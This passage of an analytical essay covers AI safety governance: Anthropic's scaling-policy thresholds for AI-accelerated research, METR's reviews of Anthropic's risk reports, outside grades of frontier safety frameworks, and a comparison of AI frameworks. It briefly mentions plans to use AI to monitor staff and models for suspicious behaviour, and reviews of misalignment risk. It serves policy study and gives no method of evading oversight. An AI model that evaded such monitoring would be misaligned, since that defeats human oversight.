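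On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold but that it was getting harder to be sure. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and turned protection against states into a recommendation for the industry. The remaining threshold is two years' worth of progress in a single year, which Williams and Freund note is how Anthropic had previously measured the higher threshold.

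METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* then objected that the argument in the company's February risk report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The August report concluded that progress had accelerated, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If a capability score would normally rise by 10 points a year, the threshold of two would mean a rise of 20 points, and 1.97 would mean 19.7. No existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish those.

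The private version was also less confident. In it, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

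On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus for the company's share offering, but found no separate announcement. In the first version of the prospectus, 15 days earlier, Anthropic had warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. In the amended version, it admitted that this had happened before. Securities law may have prompted this candour as much as the safety policy did, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

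Under version 2.2, the same finding would probably have required Anthropic to have state-level security or invoke its escape clause. The finding instead commits the company, under the current policy, to pursuing goals on its own roadmap, including recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications", according to the prospectus.

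Then on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. This is a training decision, and its purpose resembles what the old policy would have required. But in the key paragraph, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei attributes the delay to a decision to hold the company to a higher standard and doesn't mention the scaling policy. The threshold may have prompted the delay, or the same worries may have led to both.

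### Outside grades

Outside evaluators have mostly rated these frameworks poorly. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best parts of all 12 would have reached only 52%. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

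These grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company could score well with an excellent policy that its staff ignore. METR's reviews are better evidence because METR saw private material, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a good reason to withhold details, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

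### Comparing the pairs

The natural comparison for frontier safety frameworks is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House, starting in July 2023. Anthropic signed these commitments two months before it published its own policy, so the two can be compared within one company at almost the same time. Sixteen companies eventually signed. The commitments included a promise to invest in protecting model weights but didn't specify how much protection a particular model needed, whereas Anthropic's policy set the level of protection based on test results.

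The table compares each widely used framework with its less successful counterpart. The entries are judgements based on the history above.

| Framework | Named owner | Fixed moment of use | Cost of ignoring it | Fit with existing tools | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD AI Principles** | OECD and its member governments | When legislators define AI | Very little | Wording that a law can copy | Revised in 2023 and 2024 |
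| Asilomar principles | Future of Life Institute | None | None | None | No new edition |
| **Model cards** | Whoever releases the model | Upload or launch | Criticism; fines under some laws | Part of the model's web page | Hugging Face updates its template |
| Datasheets | Whoever creates the dataset | Publication of the data | Very little | Long form, meant for completion by hand | No central maintainer |
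| **NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001** | NIST and ISO; managers in each company | Set by a law, contract or audit | Loss of a legal defence or a customer | Similar to existing risk and quality systems | Guidance and standards staff |
| ALTAI | An expert group that disbanded | None | None | Separate questionnaire | No new edition |
| **Frontier safety frameworks** | Often a named executive or committee | Model tests, before release | Criticism; fines in California | Builds on tests developers already run | Frequent rewrites, some of them weaker |
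| White House commitments | No particular person in each company | Some testing before release | Criticism | General promises | Little after the administration changed |

The most consistent differences within the pairs are that all four widely used frameworks gave people something that fit into work they were already doing, and that someone kept revising them. Having a set point at which to use the framework is a less reliable difference, because datasheets have one and NIST's framework doesn't have one of its own.

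Having a named owner inside the company may do more to help a framework affect deployment than to help it spread. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance, and staff can report violations anonymously. Model cards spread widely without giving anyone the authority to stop a launch. Practitioners also told researchers that authority matters, but the pattern is based on one company.

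A fixed deadline also does little if missing it has no consequences. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. British politicians accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, but the model stayed on sale.

### Could the explanation be wrong?

The biggest problem is that these explanations were found by starting with successful frameworks and looking for what they had in common. Imagine 200 frameworks, 100 with a named owner and 100 without, and suppose that only four became widely used, all of them with owners. Someone who studied only those four would find that every success had an owner. But 96 of the 100 frameworks with owners would have failed, so an organisation that appointed one would still have only a 4% chance of success. The four comparisons above are better than looking at successes alone, but choosing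 each counterpart by hand makes it easy to find the expected pattern.

Some of these features also result from success. Hugging Face maintains its model card template because thousands of people use it, and Texas gave NIST's framework legal weight after it was already well known. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of frameworks from an old inventory, such as AlgorithmWatch's, and have people who don't know what happened to them rate each one as it was on the day it came out. Other researchers could then measure each framework's uptake five years after its release. This would cost far less than a trial with 580 product teams.

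A powerful sponsor may be necessary for a framework to affect deployment, but it isn't enough. The OECD has governments as members, NIST is part of one, and Anthropic is among the leading AI companies. A rich sponsor can pay for good design and upkeep, and can also persuade others to adopt a framework even if its design makes no difference. The Asilomar comparison can't rule out sponsorship as the whole explanation. The other comparisons provide some evidence against it, since the European Commission backed ALTAI and the White House backed the voluntary commitments. Model cards aren't a clear exception to the need for a sponsor, because their authors worked mostly at Google.

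Human rights and environmental frameworks have been around longer than AI frameworks, so experience with them could help. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends building on established standards for responsible business, assessing risks continually, and combining general processes with detailed rules for specific problems. It also points out that a company may achieve little by holding back a system if another company releases something similar, which is close to Anthropic's argument for version 3.0.

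Some of this advice matches the table, particularly on fit and upkeep. But the ten insights passed what Allison-Hope and colleagues call a "repetition test", meaning that experienced practitioners repeatedly give the same advice. Experts can repeat bad advice, and the test doesn't check whether organisations that followed the advice did better. Four of the five authors were at Google or had recently worked there, so they know how a large company operates but may have a narrow view of what would constrain one.

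Their own examples are mixed. They praise the OECD for referring to established business standards in its 2024 revision and criticise NIST's framework for leaving them out. But NIST's framework still spread, and Congress had borrowed the OECD's definition years before the revision. The US State Department published a guide in 2024 linking NIST's framework to human rights, and the government later archived the guide. A better fit with human rights standards doesn't explain which frameworks spread, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

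Wide use also doesn't prove benefit, since a definition used in 50 laws protects nobody if the laws are bad. The benefit is uncertain even for the ASL-3 safeguards, the best case here. The classifiers blocked most attacks in tests, but they are meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, and we would expect a year without a biological attack with or without them. To estimate how much they help, researchers would have to compare how far people with basic laboratory training get towards making a harmless stand-in for a weapon when they use the same model with and without its safeguards.
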